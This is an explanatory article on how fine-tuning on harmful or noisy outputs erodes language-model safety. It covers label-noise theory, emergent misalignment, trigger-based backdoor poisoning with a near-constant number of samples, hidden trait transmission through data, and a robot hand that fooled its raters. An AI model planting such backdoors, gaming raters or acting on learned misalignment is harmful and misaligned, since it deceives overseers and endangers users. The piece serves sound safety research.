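# Training language models to resist harmful or noisy training outputs, and whether the resistance transfers across attacks

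## How a language model learns from a bad answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first pre-train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, both good and bad. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the completion the model should produce. Some of this fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, and some, usually called safety training or alignment, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. A company that wants the model for a particular job, such as sorting customer complaints, often fine-tunes it again on its own data.

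Some completions in fine-tuning data are mistaken, and others are harmful, meaning that the developer's rules forbid them. A harmful completion typically complies with a dangerous request. In standard fine-tuning, each update raises the probability of the completions it trains on, whether they are good or bad, and a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Researchers have developed methods that make a model resist such examples, and some have tested whether a model that resists one kind of attack also resists others.

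### The loss and the push on each token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the completion the network gives every token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ of $T$ tokens, fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the target tokens:

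$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the completion before token $t$. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain that the target at every position in this formula is a distribution with all its weight on the token in the data, as if that token were the only right continuation. This assumption is often slightly false for ordinary data, since most things can be said in several ways, and it is false from the first word of a harmful completion.

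Training pushes the logits in the direction opposite to the derivative of the loss. For a single target token $y$ with probability $p$, the loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative is $p - 1$ with respect to the target's logit $z_y$, and $p_k$ with respect to any other logit $z_k$. Training therefore pushes the target's logit up in proportion to $1 - p$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also notes.

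A training token changes a model more when the model gives it a lower probability. Suppose the training data answers a dangerous request with a completion that opens by complying, and a safety-trained model gives the opening token a probability of 0.01. The loss on that token is 4.61, and the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.99. A familiar token in a benign completion, with a probability of 0.5, has a loss of 0.69 and a gradient magnitude of 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, the magnitude is only 0.01.

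A factor of two between 0.99 and 0.5 may not sound like much, but the tokens that go down matter as well. Suppose that 0.95 of the probability sat on a token that opens a refusal, with the last 0.04 scattered thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The refusal token then gets a downward push of 0.95, far more than any other. If each update moved every logit by exactly the size of its push, the compliant token would climb from 1% to about 6%, then 26%, then 53%, in three updates. (Real updates change weights that all tokens share, so these figures are only an illustration.)

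*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, on 100 harmful pairs. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Loss and gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens of the completion than at later ones. This fits the formula, because safety training mainly makes the opening of a harmful answer improbable. Once the opening is in place, the rest of the answer is not as unlikely, so it produces a smaller gradient.

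*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation for why that curve starts slowly and speeds up in the middle. It defines an alignment score, the probability that the model gives an acceptable completion, and derives how one update changes it. The formula includes the probability of an acceptable completion multiplied by the probability of an unacceptable one. This product is 0.0099 when the odds are 99 to 1 and 0.25 when they are even. The visible change in behaviour is therefore greatest around the halfway mark, even though the push on the logits is greatest at the beginning, when the harmful answer is rarest. A developer who tests the model after one or two updates may see very little change.

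To find the tokens that carry refusals, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B with the base model without safety training on harmful prompts. They picked out the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I" and "cannot". Raising the scores of those tokens in the base model cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised the share to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens changed almost nothing (35.0% and 34.0%). The drop to 0.5% is a bit circular, since a model that favours the vocabulary of refusal will refuse. Their fine-tuning result is more telling. When they fine-tuned the safety-trained version on school mathematics with harmful examples mixed in, its average probability for these tokens fell with each epoch, and its safety fell too. They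 acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it is the one we would expect from the gradient.

### What the gradient leaves out

A model can give the target token a low probability $p$ for two different reasons. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a gap in the model's knowledge, where the token is right but the model has yet to learn it, from a conflict, where the token contradicts something the model already had right. The push is $1 - p$ in both cases. The central difficulty for any defence that works on the loss is that the target's probability alone may not distinguish an unfamiliar medical fact from a harmful answer.

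The size of the gradient also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. When $p = 0.01$ and one rival token holds all the rest, the gradient over all the logits has a length of about 1.40; when the rest is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, the length is about 0.99. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "confident conflict" when the model strongly favours a token other than the target, as in the first case. Leaving such tokens out of the loss during training on mathematics almost eliminated the usual decline in the model's general abilities. The training data contained no harmful examples, so the experiment measured forgetting and did not directly test safety. Still, training a model on a compliant answer to a request it would firmly refuse creates a confident conflict by the paper's definition.

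An update on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, builds a whole framework on this observation, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives its basic formula. After one update on the pair $(x, y)$, the change in the log-probabilities for a different prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

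The term $G$ is the gap between prediction and target, which equals the pushes worked out above with their signs reversed. $K$ measures how much a weight change that moves the logits for $x$ also moves those for $x'$, so it reflects how similarly the network processes the two prompts. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Training on a harmful pair therefore does the most damage to the model's answers on prompts that the network processes much like its prompt, presumably other dangerous requests.

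The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful pairs also lowered its loss on harmful pairs it never saw in training. Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment barely changed how harmful the model's answers were. However, the survey also cites several studies in which training on entirely benign examples weakened refusals.

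### How bad answers get into training

Often nobody has checked the training data. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the example of a chatbot that learns from social media conversations, which include hate speech and misinformation. Sorting such material by hand is slow, and annotators disagree, so some harmful completions are labelled benign. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, varying the proportion of harmful ones. A separate classifier judged 35.2% of the model's answers harmful when 10% of the pairs were harmful, and 40.9% when 30% were. When the researchers removed every pair labelled harmful from the 30% mixture, the model still scored 32.0%, so the labelled harm accounts for about nine percentage points of the 40.9%. The rest may come from mislabelled pairs, the fine-tuning itself, or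 the classifier's errors.

Customers are a second source of bad answers. Several companies let users upload a file of examples and fine-tune a model on it, then run the resulting model on the company's machines. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences, the provider usually does the expensive safety training once, then runs a light second round on each customer's file and assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests. The second round typically trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added alongside the model's frozen weights. Repeating the safety training after every upload would be expensive, and a survey by Huang and colleagues adds that it might also weaken the skill the customer paid for. They consider accidental uploads of harmful examples more common than deliberate ones. However, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) cites a 2024 finding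 by Qi and colleagues that an attacker could compromise OpenAI's GPT models with as few as ten harmful examples. Inspecting the file won't always catch an attack, because attackers can build a dataset in which no single example looks suspicious. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists this technique among the abuses of fine-tuning services.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model bad answers without any bad data. The model writes its own completions, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward often comes from preference data, which record which of two completions to the same prompt a person or a judge model preferred. If the annotators favoured the wrong completions, or the reward function has a loophole, a bad output can earn a high score, and training then reinforces it.

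The strength of the push is different, though. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the two gradients side by side. In reinforcement learning the reward multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, and only completions that the model actually produces contribute. Fine-tuning amounts to the same update with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the data, divided by the probability of that match. The division cancels out the rarity of the answer. For a single token with a reward of 1, where all other tokens earn nothing, the average push under reinforcement learning is $p(1 - p)$. At $p = 0.01$ that comes to 0.0099, a hundredth of the push under fine-tuning. So in the plainest version of the algorithm a flawed reward does little while the bad output is rare, and the effect builds as the output becomes more common. (Many practical versions rescale the rewards,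 which changes the numbers.)

### Attacks, and how researchers score them

"Attack" has two senses in this literature, and a defence against one may not help against the other. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, which makes clear which sense is meant.

An attack on the training data or the weights changes the model itself. A customer of a fine-tuning service controls only the uploaded examples, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and can filter those examples, alter the loss or repair the model afterwards. Someone who has downloaded an open model's weights controls the entire process, so the developer can intervene only before release. In both cases the damage persists, and the model will answer plainly worded dangerous requests.

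An attack through the prompt does not change the model's weights. The attacker might add text that an automated search has found to suppress refusals, or supply the first words of the model's answer for it to continue. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* traces both prompt attacks and training attacks to one weakness, which is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If that is right, some protection against one kind of attack could carry over to the other, though experiments are needed to measure how much.

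The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing under a given attack. A related measure is judged harmfulness, the share of a model's answers that a classifier or another language model labels harmful. The two can differ because a rambling reply with no dangerous information does not count as a refusal, but the judge may label it harmless. In practice, many papers use a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, which makes the two measures hard to tell apart.

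An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. The defence that Wang and colleagues built around refusal tokens left attack success rates of 5.75% to 9.27% on StrongREJECT and 13.50% to 29.50% on HarmBench, both standard sets of harmful requests. Comparing one defence's StrongREJECT score with another's HarmBench score would therefore show almost nothing about which defence was better.

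A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also report task accuracy, the share of correct answers on the task the customer fine-tuned the model for. For open-ended answers, they may instead measure similarity to reference answers. These scores help show when a defence has made the model useless, but they are a poor way to detect harm. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, a model trained on data in which 30% of the pairs were harmful scored 0.504 for similarity to good reference answers, compared with 0.511 after purely benign training.

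## Harmful answers as wrong labels, and where the comparison fails

Machine-learning researchers studied bad training data long before chatbots existed. They call wrong target outputs "label noise" because the target in most of their experiments is a label, such as "cat" for a photograph. For a language model, the label for a prompt is a completion, so a harmful completion can count as a wrong label. We might therefore use results on label noise to estimate how many harmful completions a model can tolerate in its training data. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on where the errors occur in the data, and harmful answers tend to occur where they do the most damage.

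### Three kinds of noise

For a prompt $x$, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the clean target distribution, which spreads its weight over the completions the developer would accept. For a dangerous request these are mostly refusals in various wordings. A noise process $T(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)$ gives the probability that the dataset contains $\tilde{y}$ where it should have contained $y$. The completions in the dataset then follow a different distribution:

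$$\tilde{q}(\tilde{y} \mid x) = \sum_y T(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)\, q(y \mid x)$$

The noise rate for a prompt, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the probability that $\tilde{y}$ is unacceptable. People usually quote the overall noise rate, which is the average of $\varepsilon(x)$ over all prompts.

Noise models differ in what $T$ may depend on. Under uniform noise, every example has the same chance of an error, and the replacement label is picked at random from all the labels. Under class-dependent noise, the errors depend on the correct label, as when annotators mistake a handwritten 4 for a 9 more often than for a 0. Input-dependent noise varies with the example itself, so a blurred 4 is mislabeled more often than a neat one. Harmful completions are an extreme case of input-dependent noise, since most of them answer dangerous requests.

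### Why a majority of correct labels is enough

Take a review that is either positive or negative. Someone flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, and the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$. When the label in the data is correct, training pushes its logit up by $1 - p$. When the label is flipped, training pushes the correct logit down by $p$. The average push is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)(1 - p) - \varepsilon p = 1 - \varepsilon - p$$

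The correct label gains probability until $p$ reaches $1 - \varepsilon$. With 40% of the labels flipped, that limit is 0.6, so a model that always picks the likelier label would still make no mistakes. It learns more slowly, because the average push from $p = 0.5$ is 0.1 instead of the 0.5 it would be with clean labels. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information about which answer is correct, and above 50% the model learns the wrong label.

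This protection depends on the model picking its most likely answer, but chatbots usually sample from their probabilities. If a dataset answers dangerous requests with nine refusals for every harmful answer, a chatbot that matched the data perfectly would still comply about one time in ten.

When there are more than two labels, the correct one only has to be the most common. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this in image classifiers in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added $\alpha$ randomly labelled ones for each. The highest level they tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was $\alpha = 100$, where about 11 labels in every 101 were correct and each wrong digit accounted for 10. A small network still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten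 classes, accuracy stayed above 85% at $\alpha = 10$.

Their explanation is that random errors cancel out. Averaged over an infinitely large batch with $m$ possible labels, the loss is proportional to

$$-\langle \log p_{y^*} \rangle - \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \langle \log p_k \rangle$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label and the angle brackets mean an average over the data. The second term comes from the noise. It is smallest when all the labels have equal probability, so it holds back the model's confidence without favouring any particular wrong answer. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a network on this formula directly, its accuracy did not fall as $\alpha$ rose. In ordinary training with finite batches, larger batches gave more protection.

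They also tried noise that favoured certain wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one. More noise required more data. Reaching 90% on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. In all these experiments the errors could depend on the correct class but not on the particular image, and the researchers explicitly excluded errors chosen by an adversary.

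### Early learning and memorisation

A large enough network can eventually fit wrong labels too, by memorising them one at a time, but it usually learns the clean pattern first. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) credits this observation, known as early learning, to a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues. It also describes later work by Tänzer and colleagues, who studied BERT, an older language model, and split its fine-tuning on noisy data into phases of fitting, settling and memorisation.

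This is probably because the gradients from correct labels on similar inputs push the shared weights in roughly the same direction, so a single update improves many answers at once. Random errors push in conflicting directions and mostly cancel. But as the model becomes confident in the correct labels, the push $1 - p$ from each shrinks towards zero, while the push from each wrong label is still close to 1. The errors then supply most of the gradient, and further training makes the model memorise them. Stopping early is therefore a standard remedy for random noise.

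### Flipped labels in language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested how well this tolerance carries over to language models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on clean data. In the sentiment task, they swapped the positive and negative labels. In the other two, they replaced the correct answer with an unrelated one.

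| Task and measure | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1 score) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU score) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
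| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 20% of labels wrong, most of the damage is modest, as the majority argument predicts. But at 40%, Qwen2 judges sentiment only slightly better than chance, even though 60% of its training labels were correct and the researchers had it pick its most likely token at every step. The question-answering results fit the argument even less well. Qwen2 lost 18 points there, although the wrong answers were spread over a large pool and the correct answer should easily have been the most likely. The argument describes the result of training on unlimited data, and three passes over 10,000 reviews may produce a quite different one.

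Accuracy near the threshold also depends heavily on chance. The researchers retrained Llama-2 on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped, using three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. Its accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The 85.1% in the table is therefore weak evidence that larger models cope better.

The choice of which labels to flip also mattered. GPT-2 scored 82.3% on sentiment when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, but 75.5% when the researchers chose the flips by their influence on the model. The figure in their main results is also 75.5%, so some of the damage in the table may come from errors that were more harmful than random ones. Typing and grammar mistakes in the prompts barely affected sentiment or translation scores, even with 40% of the examples corrupted.

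### A small share of the data can be a whole category

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples. In 100 of them, the answer complies with a dangerous request. The other 9,900 are recipes and spreadsheet formulas, none of which refuses a dangerous request. The overall noise rate is 1%, far below anything in the table, but the noise rate among dangerous requests is 100%. The average push towards compliance on those requests, $1 - p$, therefore never turns negative.

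The benign examples do little to counteract the harmful ones, because a recipe is not much like a dangerous request. The refusals from the model's original safety training would help, but they are no longer in the data. Adding 300 examples of refusals to similar requests would lower the noise rate among dangerous requests to 25%, which is why people mix refusals into fine-tuning data.

Harmful completions also tend to be consistent with one another, since they all open by complying. Their gradients therefore add up, whereas those of random errors would cancel. Because networks learn consistent patterns first, early learning favors the harmful behavior. Four updates on harmful pairs were enough to undo most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, so stopping early enough to prevent the damage would leave hardly any time to learn the intended task.

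In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the worked example. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless, so the noise rate was 100% for fish and zero for everything else. Fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to cooking, such as how to make money quickly, and compared the answers with those to versions of the questions set at sea.

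On the ordinary versions, the models gave no misaligned answers at any mixture. On the sea versions, GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave misaligned answers to three of the questions, at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. These rates are low, but a developer who ran only the ordinary versions would have missed the problem entirely. The same model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty. Diluting the bad data had limited the misaligned answers to the sea versions but had not eliminated them.

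A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the plain questions. When the researchers added an instruction that made the questions resemble coding tasks, the rate was 22.3% at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%. For GPT-4.1 it was 31.2% and 43.3%. The overall noise rate rose four and a half times while GPT-4o's rate hardly moved, which makes sense if the noise rate among coding prompts is what matters, since that was 100% throughout. (The averages do hide some odd behaviour. On a few individual questions the rate peaked at a middling mixture and then fell.)

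### Bad answers in one subject can affect others

The damage described so far was limited to prompts with bad answers and prompts like them, but it can spread much further. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight unrelated questions, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The rate was zero for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

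A noise process describes how likely each wrong answer is for each prompt. Nothing in it predicts that wrong answers to coding prompts will change what a model says about politics or medicine. The controls make the result harder still to describe as label noise. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code with prompts that asked for it, say for a computer security class. The completions were identical, and only the requests had changed. (Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the requested version did give misaligned answers when the test questions resembled its training prompts, so this control is less clean than it first looked.)

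Betley and colleagues report that models trained to comply with dangerous requests, the usual kind of harmful fine-tuning, did comply with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests. A low attack success rate is therefore not evidence that a model is free of emergent misalignment.

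*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character the model learned from pre-training text by and about malicious people. Raising that character's influence would make bad code or bad advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the character would then affect answers on other subjects too. To test this, the researchers looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal activations that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad answers. They found one that was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced them. This is good evidence that the direction has a causal role in misalignment, at least in GPT-4o.

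Sometimes no individual answer looks wrong. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model misaligned by training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. An annotator checking the remaining sequences one by one would have found no wrong labels and reported a noise rate of zero.

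Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions were picked after the fact for their interesting answers, and that a pre-registered set of 48 gave a rate of 6%. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both above 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four model families it tested, but its two open models were also above 200 billion parameters, so the results are compatible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, which makes a single percentage hard to use.

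Researchers also disagree over whether stopping training early helps. Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment in seven runs, and in five of them they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. Betley and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model kept improving at its task after misalignment had begun to grow, and doubted that stopping early would be enough. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow task and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

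Even where early stopping works, its effect is quite different from its effect on random noise. In the main experiment, where the task was writing insecure code, the model had learned the wrong labels almost completely by the stopping point, and early stopping prevented only the spread to other subjects. One of the two affected models, Qwen3-235B, also behaved much like its fully trained version under adversarial prompts, so early stopping may have hidden some of the spread rather than prevented it.

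### How much bad data a model tolerates

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tried to find what percentage of incorrect answers a fine-tuning dataset can safely contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. For every subject except coding, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 questions in each subject and to the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

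They conclude that at least half the answers must be correct before a model's performance and alignment reliably recover. The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of bad data. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data badly damages performance in the subject but does not affect moral alignment. In the results section, the effect on both is described as insignificant, and in the conclusion, both drop dramatically. The "100% correct" baseline is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so some of the damage could come from fine-tuning itself. The 50% figure is better treated as a rough description of these experiments than as a reliable limit.

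*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports different thresholds for another set of mixtures, each with 6,000 examples in total. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, but already at 25% for subtly wrong health advice. The malicious-character direction was more active at 5% bad data, when the standard questions still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also found misaligned answers in models trained on 5% insecure code, provided the questions resembled the training data. The threshold for insecure code is therefore 75% or it is 5% or lower, depending on the test.

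A noise rate also treats all bad examples as equally harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to emergent misalignment. The examples identified as harmful were broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones varied with the model's family and size. Two datasets with the same noise rate could therefore do very different amounts of damage, and which one does more could depend on the model.

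### A fixed number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding clean data makes a dataset safer against backdoors, as it would if the percentage of poisoned data were the right measure. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

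The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern with a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally and comply when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each dataset contained as many refusals to harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the noise rate was 50% among all harmful requests but 100% among those with the trigger. The model learned to distinguish harmful requests with the trigger from those without it. Refusals therefore protect a model only on prompts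 that it does not distinguish from the poisoned ones.

I do not think these results contradict the 2017 image experiments, even though they look like the opposite. The same account of learning covers both, since a network can pick out a small, consistent pattern from a lot of unrelated material. That pattern was the correct labels in the image experiments and the poison in the backdoor experiments. However, the random labels competed with the correct ones on the same images, so more noise called for more correct labels. Clean documents without the trigger do not compete with the poison in this way, so adding more of them barely weakens its effect.

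Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training after pre-training. A different backdoor, which made the model switch languages, slowly weakened when they continued pre-training on clean data alone. The experiments therefore show how little poisoned data it takes to plant a simple behaviour, but not how often that behaviour would remain in a finished product.

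### Whether raters' mistakes average out

The same question comes up for human feedback, even without an attacker. Some alignment researchers argue that people who rate a model's answers make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one. Training a model to score well with those raters rewards it for learning the mistakes, because predicting them is part of predicting the ratings. More data averages out random errors but makes systematic ones easier to learn. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, because this made it look to the raters as if the hand were holding the ball.

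The reply is that deep networks tolerate noise. If an image classifier can learn from data with 20 wrong labels for each right one, even when the errors favour one wrong class, then somewhat biased ratings should make a language model only somewhat worse. Defenders of this view add that the robot hand learned everything from the ratings, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training and feedback only adjusts it. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model on human preferences in 2020, small departures from the original model improved the summaries. Larger departures made them worse, although the reward model, trained to predict the ratings, kept scoring them higher.

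The noise results support the reply only where correct ratings are the most common for every kind of answer that the model can recognise. A rater who misjudges 5% of answers at random easily meets that condition, but it fails if the misjudged 5% are always the confident and wrong answers, because nearly every rating of those answers is then a mistake. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* hints at this in its review of past work, which reports that BERT, an earlier language model, coped well with artificial label noise but got substantially worse under realistic noise that depended on the input. How much harm the learned mistakes would do is a separate matter. Flattery is a much smaller problem than deception, and the tolerance of image classifiers for wrong digit labels is little help in predicting which of the two a given set of raters will teach.

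## What a usable method must achieve: scalability and competitiveness

In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that safety alone is easy, since a developer could prevent every harmful completion by releasing a spreadsheet instead of a language model. For him, the real question is how much a developer must give up to get safety. He wants methods that are secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method still works when someone is trying to break it, so an attack success rate measures security.

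A method is scalable if it keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. It is competitive if a model built with it is about as capable and efficient as the best model the developer could build by any means. Christiano's more precise test of competitiveness is that the fraction of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

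Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, turns much the same test into a formula. Let $B(N)$ be the effort needed to hold a model of size $N$ to a fixed safety target, and assume that it follows a power law:

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{B(N)}{N} = aN^{\alpha - 1}$$

If the developer's total budget grows in proportion to $N$, the share spent on safety shrinks when $\alpha$ is below 1 and grows when $\alpha$ is above 1. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a model ten times larger costs about four times as much to protect, so the share falls by 60%. At $\alpha = 1.2$, the same increase in size raises the cost almost sixteenfold, so the share grows by more than half.

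### What has to scale

Large models are expensive to train, so researchers usually test defences on small ones and hope that the results carry over. Canale proves that this hope can be too optimistic when the cost has several parts that grow at different rates. In an invented example, the cost is $9N^{0.5} + N^{1.2}$, where $N$ is model size and the smallest model tested has $N = 1$. Near that size the total grows roughly as $N^{0.57}$, because the slower-growing part makes up 90% of it. Extending that trend to a model 100 times larger predicts a cost of 138, but the formula gives 341. At the larger size, the cost is growing slightly faster than the model.

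A pilot experiment in the same paper gives tentative evidence of this pattern. On Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as $N^{0.48}$ overall, but the exponent rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about the exponents for the most advanced models.

Larger models may also learn harmful behaviour faster. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned it more quickly from poisoned data. If so, a defence has to get stronger as models grow to keep the damage constant. However, model size made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, so the effect probably depends on the behaviour or the stage of training.

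Larger datasets can overwhelm a filter whose accuracy stays the same. If 1% of 10,000 examples are harmful and the filter catches 99% of those, it misses one. In a million examples with the same share, it misses 100. For backdoors the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share, so the larger dataset would be in more danger. (An attacker who can plant only a fixed number of examples gains nothing from this, since the filter would miss about as many in either dataset.)

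The share of harmful data can be anything from zero to 100%, and the developer rarely knows it in advance. A method should therefore do little damage when every example is good. But someone who has downloaded a model can train it on nothing but harmful examples. A method that relies on good examples outnumbering bad ones fails in that case, and it can fail at a much lower share of harmful data if the bad examples fill a whole category of prompts.

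The hardest case is when nobody can say which completions are harmful. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes three problems with judging answers at the edge of human knowledge: experts may disagree, overseers may make systematic mistakes, and good judgements may be too expensive to collect in quantity. One proposal is to train only on easy tasks, where the labels are reliable, and hope the model generalises to hard ones. Another is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and hope it does better than the supervisor, as in a 2023 study that used GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. Both avoid the need for perfect labels on hard tasks, but they work only if the model generalises as intended.

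Canale's pilot suggests that knowing a backdoor's trigger makes the backdoor easier to remove. When the researcher knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without that knowledge left it in place at four of the five model sizes.

### The alignment tax

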